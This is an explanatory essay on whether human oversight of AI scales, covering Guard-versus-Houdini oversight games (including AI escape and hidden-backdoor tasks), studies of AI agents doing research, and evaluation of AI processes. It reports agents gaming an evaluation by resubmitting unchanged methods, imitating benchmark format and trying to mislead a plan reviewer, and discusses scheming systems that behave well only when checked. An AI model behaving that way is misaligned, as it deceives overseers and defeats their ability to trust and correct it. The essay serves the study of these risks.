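Oversight that works today might fail as the gap between the overseer and the AI system grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to defeat it. They gave every model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. With ratings $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

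$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

They then fitted lines relating these ratings to a model's general ability, which they measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. They used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points higher than the Guard's.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
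|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who guessed would succeed 50% of the time. The 10% figure for Backdoor Code relies on extending the fitted lines well beyond the observed results. In the games actually played, even the strongest Houdinis won only about half the time against the weakest Guards.

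These estimates already account for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so if each had an independent 90% chance of success, three stages would all succeed only 73% of the time. Engels and colleagues note that real stages may not be independent.

The games have known winners, so they don't need a substitute for an answer key, but applying the results to future models assumes that the fitted lines continue. The results also can't supply a base rate for how often models will try to defeat oversight, because every Houdini had instructions to do so. They measure how often oversight works against a model that is trying to defeat it.

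### Two studies of AI research

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on open-ended research. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

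They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well, debugging their equipment and running hundreds of experiments. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on promising ones too early, and presented weak negative results as important findings. One agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in a model's data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. A second attempt at that question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same problems.

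The authors had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusions. But they knew that an AI system had written the papers, which may have influenced their judgment. Expert review is also an imperfect standard. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. However, Kirgis and colleagues describe the two rejections as unambiguous.

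The study doesn't show how often agents succeed, because two failures in two attempts are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as 78%. It also doesn't show how good the AI reviewers were. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its objections often matched the experts'. But a reviewer that rejects everything would also never have recommended acceptance, and with no good paper to review, nobody could measure how often this one would accept good work.

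In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a task that is much easier to score. Each agent had to find a training method that reduced one of ten known problems, such as deception or sycophancy, without making the model less capable. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored every method on several benchmarks, and the agents never saw the test questions.

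For all ten problems, the best methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not tried to optimize. They also improved results in nearly all of a series of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. For the seven problems on which 28 human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good, chance alone would put the highest measured score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

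The agents sometimes cheated. An AI monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In others, it had imitated the benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. If it caught only half, the true figure would be about 4.9%. The final check used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so the checker and the agents could share blind spots. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

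Their benchmarks can't score problems nobody has identified, failures too rare to appear in tests, or behavior that changes after further training. Chen and colleagues say their results may not apply to open-ended research. The two studies are therefore fairly consistent. Agents did well where a program could score each attempt and badly where success depended on judging what the evidence showed.

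### Is checking easier than producing?

Many plans for overseeing AI research assume that people can check work they couldn't have produced, and often they can. A program can check a formal proof in Lean that took mathematicians years to find, and a benchmark can show that a training method works even if nobody knows why. Kirgis and colleagues see signs of this gap between checking and producing work in their study, where AI reviewers found serious faults in papers that AI agents couldn't fix. But they note that this doesn't prove the reviewers could recognize good work.

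The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, doubts that the available techniques would let average crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory. He considers tasks with a numerical score to improve the easiest to evaluate, experiments harder, and conceptual research harder still, because people check it mainly by thinking about it. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks without clear criteria "fuzzy" and argue that human judgment of them is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers with the same flaws would not correct this.

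A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* commented that progress in AI capabilities has objective measures, such as revenue, while people must rely on their own fallible judgment to evaluate alignment. This seems too strong, because Chen and colleagues did measure some alignment failures. But they measured known failures, and calling a system safe implies that it has no unknown ones either.

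Checking a claim is easier when one error is enough to reject it. A reviewer can refute a safety claim with a single example of dangerous behavior, but confirming it means ruling out such behavior even in situations that nobody may have thought of. Confirming claims is therefore the harder part of checking, and it is also the most important part when the base rate is low, because high specificity then matters so much.

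More capable models may not make checking easier. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticize. In their own experiments, whether debate helped depended on how much better the critic was than the judge, not on how much better a model was at checking than at solving.

### Evaluating outputs and evaluating processes

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an AI system's outputs and evaluating the process that produced them. Audits, debates and benchmarks are mostly ways to evaluate outputs. To evaluate the process, researchers can study how a system behaves on tasks where people can check the outputs well, and try to predict how it will behave where they can't. They can also use transparency techniques to examine what happens inside the model.

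This is close to process reliabilism, which also judges a belief by the process that produced it, and it has the same generality problem. To use a system's record on easy-to-check research as evidence about its other research, someone has to decide that both come from the same process. The agents in Chen et al. and Kirgis et al. used the same model but had very different records.

The problem is worse if a system may be scheming, which means deliberately misleading people about how it will behave. Suppose an honest system and a scheming one would both do good work whenever people can check it. A perfect record on 1,000 checked tasks is then equally likely from either system. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so even many such records can't help tell the two apart. Carlsmith therefore gives special importance to detecting and preventing scheming. He thinks that if people can do that, studying behavior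 could be very informative even without much transparency.

He also suggests starting with research that is easier to evaluate. AI agents could run many experiments on oversight, transparency and the detection of scheming, and people could then use the improved methods to help evaluate conceptual work. *Automation collapse* describes a similar arrangement where AI systems write the safety methods and people test them, for example with sandwiching experiments in which the human graders have extra information. People could then test a method without trusting the system that wrote it, but only on tasks where the extra information is enough to identify the right answer.
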